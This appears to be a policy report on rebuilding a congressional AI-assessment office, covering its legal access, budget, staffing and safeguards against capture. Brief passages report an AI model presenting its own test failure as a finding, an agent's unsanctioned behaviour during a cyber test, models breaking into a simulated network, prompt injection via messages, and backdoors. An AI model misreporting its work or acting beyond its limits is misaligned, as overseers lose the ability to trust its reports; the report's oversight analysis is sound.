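The *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the OTA broad rights to information but almost no means of enforcing them. A majority of the OTA's board could vote to subpoena witnesses and "books, papers, and documents", though the board was evenly divided, so this would have required votes from both parties. The act did not limit the power to federal agencies, so the board could have subpoenaed a company. But the act set no penalty for ignoring a subpoena and did not authorize the board to sue. Its wording also fits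 records much better than software. A revived board could ask an AI company for its test results, but it would have trouble arguing that a running model is a document.

Agencies also had to provide "information, suggestions, estimates, statistics, and technical assistance" when the OTA asked. For an AI office, the technical assistance could be as valuable as the records. Such an office could ask the Commerce Department's testing center to explain how it ran a test, or perhaps to rerun one with different settings. Agencies could also lend the office specialists, though the act did not require them to. The duty to provide information had no exception for secret records, but the act had no provision for what would happen if an agency refused. The GAO's law provides deadlines and a right to sue, but the GAO still lost its case against Vice President Cheney. Congress could add a similar procedure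 to the OTA's statute, along with a promise from the relevant committees to issue their own subpoenas if an agency ignored the office.

Under the same section of the act, the office "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities." Many AI model evaluations need only a laptop, an account with the company and a set of questions.

One argument for allowing evaluations is that the act lists test facilities alongside laboratories and pilot plants, which are physical installations. This suggests that Congress meant test facilities to be physical too. The act also let the OTA buy or lease any property it needed for its work, which would include computers. But a lawyer could argue that Congress wanted the OTA to study other people's tests and never conduct its own, and that a room of servers used to test AI models is a test facility in any ordinary sense.

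The ban's effect may depend on the type of test. Sending questions to a commercial model is hard to distinguish from using any other office software. Running a downloaded model on rented computers is probably also acceptable, because another company operates the equipment. The ban would be an obstacle if the office wanted to build a secure computer center for unreleased models or a simulated network for testing cyberattacks.

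Even under a strict reading of the ban, the office could have others run its tests. The word "itself" implies this, and the act let the office contract with almost anyone, including federal agencies, companies and universities. It could write the test questions, pay a contractor to run them and require the raw results, but each round of changes would take longer than if its own staff ran the tests. Congress should add a sentence stating that evaluating software is not operating a test facility, which would settle most of the doubt. It should do so before the office buys equipment, because an opponent on the appropriations committees could otherwise cite the ban as a reason to cut the office's funds.

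### The executive's own test results

The executive branch already has much of the access that Congress lacks. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Like the 2024 agreements, the new ones cover models before and after release, according to NIST. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

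Congress has no standing arrangement to receive the results, since reporting to it is not among the center's listed duties, but it can still ask for them. The center's written evaluation is an agency record. A committee can subpoena it, the GAO can send a demand letter, and a revived OTA could invoke the duty to furnish information. The center might reply that it had promised the companies confidentiality. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies keep trade secrets from the public, but states that it gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress.

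A stronger objection is that companies might show the center less if they expected committees to leak the information. They joined voluntarily and could leave, and both branches would then know less. Congress could reduce this risk by having the center send full results to a small congressional office bound by the same confidentiality rules, while committees received the conclusions and could ask for more. If testing became mandatory, companies could no longer withdraw in response, and the objection would be much weaker.

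### Classified records and cleared staff

Some of the most important evidence is classified, including the National Security Agency's measurements of how well models carry out cyberattacks. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see secret material, but their staff do. Even when someone has a clearance, the agency that holds the information usually has to agree that the person needs to know it. The office would also need approved rooms and computers, and the executive branch could delay it at each stage.

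The GAO's right to sue is little help here because it has an exception for foreign intelligence. The intelligence committees are in a stronger position because federal law requires the president to keep them fully and currently informed about intelligence activities. An office could probably get more access by lending its cleared experts to those committees and working under their authority than by demanding records in its own name. In return, it would have to let the committees control what it could tell other members of Congress.

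Congress seems to have expected the OTA to handle some secrets, because the 1972 act barred publication that would violate security statutes. An AI office could write one version of a report for cleared readers and another for everyone else. The public version could at least state what the office had asked to see, what the agency had refused and whether the missing material affected its conclusions. A committee could use this information to decide where to press the agency harder. METR does something similar in its statements about redactions.

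### Government AI that reports to Congress

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the government's AI systems could be built to alert Congress to wrongdoing on their own, send designated committees updates in real time or comply automatically with congressional subpoenas. If AI agents replace employees who might have spoken up, Congress would lose information, and these features could make up for some of that loss. They are posed as research questions, and the paper does not claim to have a working design.

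A system that reports wrongdoing would have to recognize it first. Suppose government agents carry out ten million tasks a year, and 100 of them break the law. A system that caught 90 of the 100 but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 lawful tasks would send Congress about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for each real case it caught. Committee staff would soon stop reading the reports, many of which would contain private or secret information about people who had done nothing wrong.

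The reporting channel would also be a target. A foreign intelligence service that could forge a subpoena, or trick the system into treating another document as one, might receive government secrets without breaking into anything. A system that responded only to verified requests over a secure network would be safer, but if the executive ran the verification, officials could block requests they disliked.

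The constitutional objection is that an automatic reply would hand over records before the president could claim executive privilege, a right to keep some internal communications confidential. When a committee subpoenas an agency now, the two sides usually negotiate over what the committee will receive. The Justice Department has resisted much milder ideas. In 1998 it opposed, on constitutional grounds, a bill to let intelligence employees take classified information to Congress without their superiors' approval. Congress settled for a law under which employees' complaints normally reach it through an inspector general and the head of the agency.

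These objections are strongest against systems that decide what to disclose. They are weaker against regular reports, which Congress has long required from agencies and could also make a condition of funding for AI. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open how far Congress can use its control over procurement to shape how government AI works, and they ask how anyone could be sure that a system contains no hidden backdoor that makes it behave lawlessly. An agency could also give its most sensitive work to a system that does not report at all. Congress would therefore need experts with the right to inspect the systems, however good the automatic reports were.

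A more modest design would keep people in charge of disclosure. Each system would keep a log of its actions that its operators could not alter, and would send the responsible committee a monthly count of its tasks, errors and overrides. When a subpoena arrived, the system would immediately collect and index the relevant records. Officials would then have a fixed period, perhaps the 20 days that the GAO's law allows for a reply, to remove secrets or let the president claim privilege. The president could still withhold the records, but the committee would have an index of what was missing, and the agency could no longer blame delays on the time needed to search its files.

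## Budgeting, staffing and equipping the office

An office with the right to inspect an agency's AI system also needs money to hire people who can do it. The OTA's budget for fiscal 1995 was $21.3 million, or about $149,000 for each of its 143 authorized posts. The Congressional Research Service puts that budget at $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, or about $234,000 a post. Prices across the economy have risen by roughly 28% since 2019, so the same office would cost about $43 million in 2026, or $300,000 a post.

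That cost included salaries, rent, travel and many contractors, whom the OTA's managers considered essential for reports on emerging fields. It falls to about $225,000 per job when spread over the 190 jobs the office had in 1995. At these rates, the $6 million that the OTA's supporters have requested would pay for 20 to 27 people, with no allowance for testing AI models.

### A worked budget for 40 people

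Suppose Congress wanted an AI office of 40 people, a little over a quarter of the OTA's authorized size, to complete ten studies a year. It would have 16 technical staff able to test models, 16 lawyers and policy analysts who know fields such as benefits or defense, and eight managers and support staff. The prices for using and testing models come from published figures. The other unit costs are assumptions, which readers can replace to recalculate the total.

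| Yearly cost | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 16 × $190,000 | 3.04 |
| Analysts and lawyers | 16 × $150,000 | 2.40 |
| Managers and support staff | 8 × $145,000 | 1.16 |
| Benefits | 35% of salaries | 2.31 |
| Contractors | 5 full-time × $400,000 | 2.00 |
| Expert panels and outside reviewers | 10 studies × $50,000 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary offices | 8,000 square feet × $60 | 0.48 |
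| Secure rooms and computers | $3 million spread over 10 years, plus $0.7 million upkeep | 1.00 |
| Model use | 40 people × 230 days × $100 | 0.92 |
| Evaluations | $1.5 million to build two large tests, plus 720 runs × $429 | 1.81 |
| Travel, training and equipment | 40 × $15,000 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | | **16.22** |

The office would cost about $405,000 a post, compared with $300,000 at the OTA. Secure rooms, model use and evaluations account for most of the difference. Without them the cost would be about $312,000 a post, so the other assumptions roughly match the OTA's spending.

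AI companies charge for model use by the token, a fragment of a word. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. An analyst who had it read ten million tokens and write half a million each day would spend $80 on reading and $20 on writing, which gives the $100 in the table. Ten million tokens is several million words, but an AI agent can reach that total because it often rereads the same documents at each step of a task. Anthropic also offers a version that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

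Eight managers and support staff are enough only if another agency does some of the administration. The 1972 act directs the GAO to provide the OTA with accounting, personnel and purchasing services, and lets the OTA's board and the Comptroller General decide together whether the OTA pays for them. An office created under a different law would need a similar arrangement or several more employees.

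The office would need about $14.5 million in its first year if it hired its staff evenly over the year. It would spend only half the full annual amount on salaries and benefits, but it would have to pay the whole $3 million for secure rooms at once. Delays in hiring or construction could leave some of the money unspent at the end of the fiscal year. Congress sometimes let the OTA use money left over from earlier years, and a new office should ask for the same permission from the start.

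| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40-person AI office | $16 million | 40 | $405,000 |
| OTA, fiscal 1995, in 2026 prices | $43 million | 143 authorized | $300,000 |
| CBO, fiscal 2025 | About $70 million | About 270 | $260,000 |
| GAO, fiscal 2026 | About $810 million | About 3,000 | $270,000 |
| Commerce Department's AI testing center, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | | |
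| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | About £66 million (nearly $90 million) | | |

The figure for the Commerce Department's center dates from its first full year, before it had completed most of its evaluations. The UK institute is a better guide to the cost of testing frontier models in depth, and its budget is more than five times that of the 40-person office. Congress would not need to match that budget if its office mainly checked other people's tests and ran its own only on disputed points.

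The AI office's budget would be small by congressional standards. Heller reports that the Senate's draft spending bill for fiscal 2027 totals about $5.3 billion and raises the Capitol Police budget by nearly $83 million. The AI office would cost about a fifth of that increase.

### What a $168 test leaves out

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute built to test whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The institute planted no route into the network and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It reported that the two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

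Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168 per success, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

These figures cover the computing for a successful run. They leave out the unsuccessful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and, much more importantly, the five months it took to design, build and secure the network. If six people worked on it throughout, at $300,000 a year each, their time cost $750,000. That adds about $21,000 to each of the 36 runs. The table uses the same $750,000 for each of the office's two large tests.

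The institute also needed outside help. It consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and experts reviewed the network's security design. It hired a contractor for earlier test networks, according to the acknowledgements in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. It also had the version of the model without safeguards, which the public cannot buy.

Running AI tests safely also costs money. The AI Security Institute published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behavior during one of its cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described changes it had made to secure its evaluations. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The office would need staff to find such mistakes and work out how they affect the results.

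A hard test can also go out of date quickly. The institute expected Zero Energy to stay challenging for some time, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it. An office that spent its whole evaluation budget on one elaborate test could find a few months later that every new model passed.

More runs, by contrast, are cheap. A model that succeeds 78% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. To rule out any success rate below 95% by the same standard, an office would need 59 straight successes, which would cost about $10,000 at $168 per run. The institute has released a tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough, so an office could skip some of these runs.

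Simpler tests also cost far more in staff time than in computing. Suppose the office checks a commercial model on 3,000 invented benefits claims. If the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 for each claim, running it costs about $180 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. But someone who knows benefits law must first decide the right answer to every claim. At ten minutes a claim and $100 an hour, that work costs $50,000. Congress should therefore judge an evaluation budget mainly by how many skilled people it pays for.

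### Competing with AI companies for staff

Leading AI companies have advertised salaries of $300,000 or more for experienced engineers, plus shares that can be worth much more than the salary. Paying the 16 technical staff $350,000 each, with benefits still at 35%, would raise the office's total from $16.2 million to $19.7 million. At $700,000 each, it would reach $27.2 million. The office could instead pay $700,000 to only four specialists in the hardest subjects, which would bring its total to $19 million.

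Congress could afford any of these, but federal pay rules would be an obstacle. The 1972 act sets the OTA director's pay at level III of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior federal officials, and the deputy's at level IV. In 2026 those levels are about $210,000 and $197,000. The act lets the director set everyone else's pay under policies approved by the board. The board could allow higher pay for scarce specialists, unless another law or a spending bill prevented it, but some engineers would then earn several times as much as the director.

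Members of Congress might object too. Their salary has been $174,000 since 2009, and the Senate's draft bill would continue to block cost-of-living increases. The $190,000 average in the worked budget is already higher, so the office's opponents could easily attack a request for $700,000. The office might do better to recruit people who want public service or a break from company work, and offer them interesting problems and unusual access, though it would still lose some of the best candidates.

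### Temporary staff, loans and contractors

Short appointments help with recruitment because an engineer can join for a year or two without giving up a career in industry or research. They also bring in people who have worked on recent models. Their main drawback is the time spent training replacements. If new technical staff need three months to learn the job, an office that replaces all 16 every year loses four person-years of work, a quarter of its technical capacity. With two-year appointments it loses an eighth. The loss is greater for classified work, because someone on a one-year appointment who waits six months for a security clearance has only half the term left.

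The office also needs people who remember why it trusted one test and rejected another, or which agency official gave a misleading answer two years ago. A sensible mix might be eight permanent technical staff and eight on two-year appointments. Four people would leave each year, and their replacements would together spend about one person-year learning the job.

Staff on loan from executive agencies can start more quickly and may already have clearances. Agencies need not charge the OTA for them, so a specialist from the Commerce Department's testing center could join a study at little cost. But the office should not ask that specialist to judge the center's work, since their next promotion may depend on its managers. When the loan ends, the agency also gets back someone who knows how Congress investigates it. Fellows paid by outside funders would also cost the office little, but would pose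 some risk to its independence.

Contractors suit work that needs rare skills for a few months, such as building a simulated network. They helped the OTA cover many subjects under its limit on employees. But the overruns of the 1970s could easily recur in AI studies when a new model appears partway through and changes the questions. Contractors also take their knowledge with them when they leave. The office should require them to hand over the test code, the raw results and notes on what failed. It should also assign a permanent employee to rerun part of each test before the contract ends.

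A limit on the number of employees would make these problems worse. If appropriators gave the office the full $16 million but capped it at 25 people, it could still buy expertise from contractors, but it would have fewer employees able to judge their work. A budget ceiling alone would control the cost and let the director choose the mix of employees and contractors.

### The AI tools that congressional staff may use

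*Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Senate Sergeant at Arms approved three AI chat systems for staff to use in official work: OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Chat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Senate policy forbids AI systems that can access internal drives, email, Teams chats or other Senate resources on their own, which rules out agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

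McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices cannot use the more advanced tools at the center of the AI safety debate. Staff who draft rules for AI agents may never have watched an agent work through a long task or go wrong.

The ban is reasonable because an agent that can read a senator's email could leak it by mistake, and an outsider might hide instructions for the agent in an incoming message. A support agency could reduce this danger by running agents on separate computers that hold only public documents and test data. If those computers were outside the Senate's network, the reason for the ban would mostly not apply, though the agency would still need clear rules for moving results back.

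The House has taken a similar path with chat systems. In September 2025 it announced a year-long trial of Microsoft's Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. By 2024 the CRS was also testing whether AI could draft bill summaries for its analysts to review, and the GAO was building a tool to help its staff search its own reports. Both agencies' uses are fairly safe because staff can check the output against a bill or report the agency already has.

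For confidential material, an office could download a model and run it on its own computers, so that no text goes to an AI company. Downloadable models are somewhat behind the best commercial ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that on cybersecurity the best downloadable model performs about as well as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. This lag would hardly matter for sorting an agency's documents, but it would matter for estimating what the newest systems can do.

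### What AI does well and badly in analytical work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, has tested models on the kind of work its employees do, which is closer to a support agency's work than most benchmarks are. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

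The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a report to Congress, a mistake like that could make a sound system look dangerous or hide a real fault.

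Progress since then has been fast, though uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a new round of tests in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

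On research tasks, the November models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. An office therefore can't rely on a model to check its own draft, or to choose between that draft and an analyst's. Because two models with similar benchmark scores performed so differently on real tasks, the office should test any tool on its own past work before buying it. For example, analysts could grade each tool's answers to 50 old requests from members without knowing which tool wrote them.

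Other evidence is less relevant to Congress but shows the same trend. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Many of the projects involve architecture, animation or audio, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well agents write memos, and newer models have since been released.

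### Which jobs AI could shorten

At the CRS, AI could speed up much of the routine work of answering a question. It can compare two versions of a bill, find earlier laws that use the same phrase, and turn a table of agency data into a chart. Epoch already automates part of its chart-making because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try. A member who wants to know what changed overnight in a 900-page bill would benefit greatly. The analyst would still need to check the important passages and know which changes the member was likely to care about.

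AI could shorten several steps of an OTA-style assessment, including searching the scientific literature, sorting thousands of public comments and writing code for model evaluations. But the other steps limit how much time it could save overall. Suppose an 18-month study spends six months gathering and reading material, four months drafting, and eight months agreeing on the question, meeting experts, waiting for agencies and responding to outside reviewers. If AI cut the time for reading and drafting by three-quarters, after counting the time people spent checking its work, the study would still take ten and a half months. To finish sooner, the office would have to hold fewer meetings, run the outside review in stages or get faster replies from agencies.

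People would also have to make most of the decisions that members are likely to dispute, such as whether a study of an AI benefits system should give more weight to the cost of wrong payments or to the harm of wrong refusals. They must hear from those affected before deciding. When a test fails, an engineer has to find out whether the model or the test setup was at fault. An analyst has to explain the result to a committee and answer its questions, including those about the office's own mistakes.

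## Preventing capture by companies, donors, parties and suppliers

An office that cannot match company salaries will be tempted to accept outside help, such as a fellow whose salary a foundation pays or an AI model that a company offers cheaply. This help could lead to capture, in which an interested party steers the office's work. That can happen without anyone falsifying a result, for example if the office drops an awkward question or consults only people who will give a comfortable answer.

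### Companies: lobbying, jobs and shares

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than one for every two members of Congress, and nearly eight for each employee of the 40-person office in the worked budget.

In its filing for that quarter, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying. In the second quarter it spent $1.97 million, compared with $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, almost as much as the OTA's supporters have requested for a whole year. In total, lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according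 to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists AI oversight and government procurement among its subjects, and shows that the company contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and two departments. The company could have been asking for more oversight or less. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some AI companies favor more oversight.

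Lobbyists are most useful to staff who have nobody else to ask. In Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), Travis Moore recalls having to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill about ten years earlier, as an aide to Representative Henry Waxman. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable". Little seems to have changed. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ personal staff who worked only on AI, though one Republican was about to hire a fellow to do so.

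Industry also reaches legislative staff through funded trips. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reports that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules, and some of the aides worked for members leading on AI legislation. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) traced similar trips, paid for by another group, through official travel disclosures, which helped reporters find the trips but did not prevent them.

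Campaign donors could influence an AI office through the legislators who set its budget. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. That amount would fund the 40-person office for 11 years.

The prospect of a job in industry may influence the office's analysts more than lobbying does. One lobbyist listed in Anthropic's first-quarter filing had worked for Representative Mark Takano for almost six years, mostly as legislative director, while Takano was trying to revive the OTA. The lobbyist left another House member's office in January 2026 and was lobbying for the company by the end of March. This is legal. Federal law generally bars senior congressional staff from lobbying their former offices for a year, but they can lobby other members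 and advise a company immediately. An analyst who hopes to make a similar move might soften a finding about a possible employer without being asked.

Shares create a more direct conflict. If an adviser owned $2 million of shares in an AI company and a testing rule cut the share price by 5%, the adviser would lose $100,000, more than half the average technical salary in the worked budget. Someone with $200,000 in a broad fund that holds a tenth of its money in AI companies would lose $1,000 if those companies' shares also fell by 5%. The office could therefore allow broad funds and ban shares in individual AI companies. It would need to write this rule itself, because the criminal law that bars executive officials from working on matters affecting their own investments does not generally cover Congress's staff.

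One sign of company capture would be that the office softened its findings about a company after the company read the draft, without new evidence. To detect this, the office could accept companies' comments only in writing and publish them with its replies. The OTA's advisory panels offered another protection by bringing together people who disagreed. But a panel of rival AI companies would not be balanced on a question where they all want the same answer.

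### Donors: who pays for Congress's AI fellows

Fellowships place technical specialists in congressional offices, usually for a year or two, and pay their salaries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits do this (Fortune, 2023). Much of the argument over these fellowships since 2023 concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service and its first donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The congressional data service Legis1 reports that Coefficient Giving has its own lobbyists.

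| Fellowship | Who pays | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. In 2023 Horizon would not say how much of its money still came from there. | Horizon selects and trains fellows and helps them find a host. It says it does not direct them to particular offices. |
| AI fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave about 35%. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. | AAAS says the companies had no say over the fellows or their offices. |
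| TechCongress | Philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. It has stopped taking company money. | TechCongress looks for a general interest in technology and is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. |

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for three senators leading on AI legislation. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had just proposed licensing AI companies, and the Horizon fellow in his office had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

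Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Other critics objected to the donor's priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on distant catastrophes would draw attention away from present problems such as bias, and that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition.

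Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Senators' offices said the senators decided policy and senior aides supervised the fellows.

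The criticism has since spread to the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats Stretton's complaint. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) reports accusations that Moskovitz's network is running a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". Some critics in 2023 thought the network's agenda would help the leading AI companies, whereas recent critics object that it promotes regulation. Politico's evidence of funding and personal ties shows how a donor could influence a bill, but it is much weaker evidence that a donor has done so.

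Preventing funders from choosing the fellows helps, but a nonprofit still needs its grant renewed next year. A company that paid a third of the cost could stop paying if the fellows caused it trouble. Signs of donor capture might include draft bills that closely follow a funder's published proposals, or repeated studies of the funder's favorite subjects. An office could compare the bills with the proposals, although a close match may only mean that the fellow and the funder agree.

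The best defense of the fellowships is that Congress would know less without them. Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Bordelon that fellows' knowledge makes them "firmer checks on special interests". Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, pointed out that most fellows leave within a year or two, so Congress soon loses that knowledge. About two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could. Hiring more of them permanently would give Congress experienced staff and end those fellows' dependence on donors.

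### Parties: choosing the questions

A party can bias an office's work by influencing which questions it studies, even if every report is accurate. Suppose one party wants to know what testing rules would cost AI companies, and the other wants to know how much damage untested models could cause. Both questions are fair, but if the office answered only the first, Congress would get accurate reports on what the rules would cost and none on the harm they might prevent.

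The OTA's evenly divided board was meant to prevent capture by one party, but there were still complaints in the 1970s that Senator Edward Kennedy had taken over the office. A balanced board also offers no protection when both parties would rather avoid a subject, such as how campaigns use AI to target voters. The director's power to start studies helps only if the director does not owe the job to one party, and there is worry that the nominee to lead the GAO would.

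The office could publish every request, who made it, and why it accepted or refused. Suppose two parties each make 15 equally good requests a year and the office has time for ten. If it chose at random, one party or the other would get at least eight of the ten in about one year in 20, so one lopsided year would be weak evidence of bias. The same party would get that many two years in a row about once in 800 two-year periods. The published record would not include requests that members never made because they expected a refusal.

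A director could also put a cautious analyst on a sensitive study or rewrite its conclusions late. To make this visible, the office could keep reviewers' comments and record who made each major change after the review. Adopting the CBO's rule on withdrawn requests would also keep a member from burying a nearly finished report.

### Suppliers: an office that depends on one company's model

An office that uses AI for much of its analysis will depend on whoever supplies the model. Suppose an analyst asks a company's model to look for weaknesses in that company's own risk report. If the company keeps and reads the queries, it will know what a committee plans to ask. A contract can forbid this, but the office would have trouble confirming that the company complied.

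The company might also change the model. Most updates are improvements, but one could make the model worse at a task the office relies on or less critical of the company. The office could keep 200 old questions with known answers and rerun them after every update. A drop from 180 correct answers to 160 would probably reflect a real change, but a drop to 174 could easily be chance. To check for favoritism, analysts could give the model the same incident report several times, changing only the company's name.

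The government can also cut off a supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and during their dispute the company raised procurement and acceptable uses of AI with members of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The designation did not bind Congress, but if an office had built all its tools on one company's models, the executive branch could disrupt its own overseer by acting against that company.

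A second supplier would keep the office working if it lost the first, and would give it another answer to compare. Running an open-weight (downloadable) model in-house would protect the office more, because its queries would stay private and nobody outside could alter or withdraw the model. However, any slant from the maker's training choices would remain.

### What the safeguards would cost

The table estimates the yearly cost of seven safeguards for the 40-person office, using the salaries and benefits in the worked budget. The server price and the amounts of staff time are assumptions.

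| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of interests, funding and meetings | $0.10 million for half a support post | Shows a conflict but not whether it mattered |
| Balanced panels | No extra money, but perhaps a month per study | People without a lobby may have no seat |
| Ban on outside money | $1.03 million to pay four fellows itself | Donors can still pay for fellows in members' offices |
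| Cooling-off periods | $0.38 million to give four departing technical staff half pay for a year | Puts off some good recruits |
| Second model supplier | $0.09 million to repeat a tenth of the AI work | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Open-weight model run in-house | $0.36 million for an engineer and a $400,000 server used for four years | Lags the best commercial models by some months |
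| Published methods | $0.11 million for two weeks of technical work per study | Cannot include secrets or private company data |

All seven measures would cost about $2.1 million a year, or 13% of the office's budget. Disclosure, published methods and a second supplier would together cost only about $0.3 million and should come first. Published methods are especially useful because a critic can rerun the analysis instead of guessing at its authors' motives.

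The ban on outside money accounts for half the total, but an office that accepted company or donor money would have to defend its funding every time it published an unwelcome result.

Cooling-off periods need the most care. A two-year ban on all AI work would put off anyone with a career in the field. A one-year ban on joining companies the person had assessed would cover the worst conflicts of interest, and half pay during that year would make the ban easier to accept.

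### Hiring people who have worked for AI companies

Many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies with the most at stake in how Congress regulates it, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* observes. Universities and independent evaluators also employ skilled people, but few of them have seen how a company decides whether a new model is ready for release. An office that wants this knowledge will mostly have to hire former company employees.

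There are good reasons to exclude former employees of AI companies. They may own shares in their old company, have friends there or hope to return. Even an honest engineer may have absorbed an employer's view of which risks are normal. Opponents of a report could also dismiss it because of its author's former employer.

Disclosure only partly answers these objections. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the committee knows the agency's bias exactly and still gets only vague advice. But the model assumes that nobody can check the agency's claims, so disclosure is more useful in an office where a colleague can rerun the test.

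The case for hiring former employees is that they can find more, because they know which tests a company runs internally, what records it is likely to keep and how it can make a poor result look better. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI and proposed the AAAS fellowship, told Bordelon that good policy requires talking "to the people who actually are doing the stuff". Mundie had an interest in saying so, but if the office excluded such people, members would still hear from them as lobbyists and would have nobody on their own side who knew as much.

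A sensible rule would let former employees of AI companies join the office if they gave up their shares in those companies, and would keep them off studies of their old employer for two years. Suppose 12 of the office's 16 technical staff came from four AI companies, three from each. A ban on hiring former employees would leave only four technical staff, while the narrower rule would leave 13 for a study of any one company. A study of rules for the whole industry is harder, because all 12 may share assumptions they learned there. One of the other four should lead it. The former employees could help with explanations and testing, but should not decide the report's conclusions.

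## Designing the office to survive a change of majority

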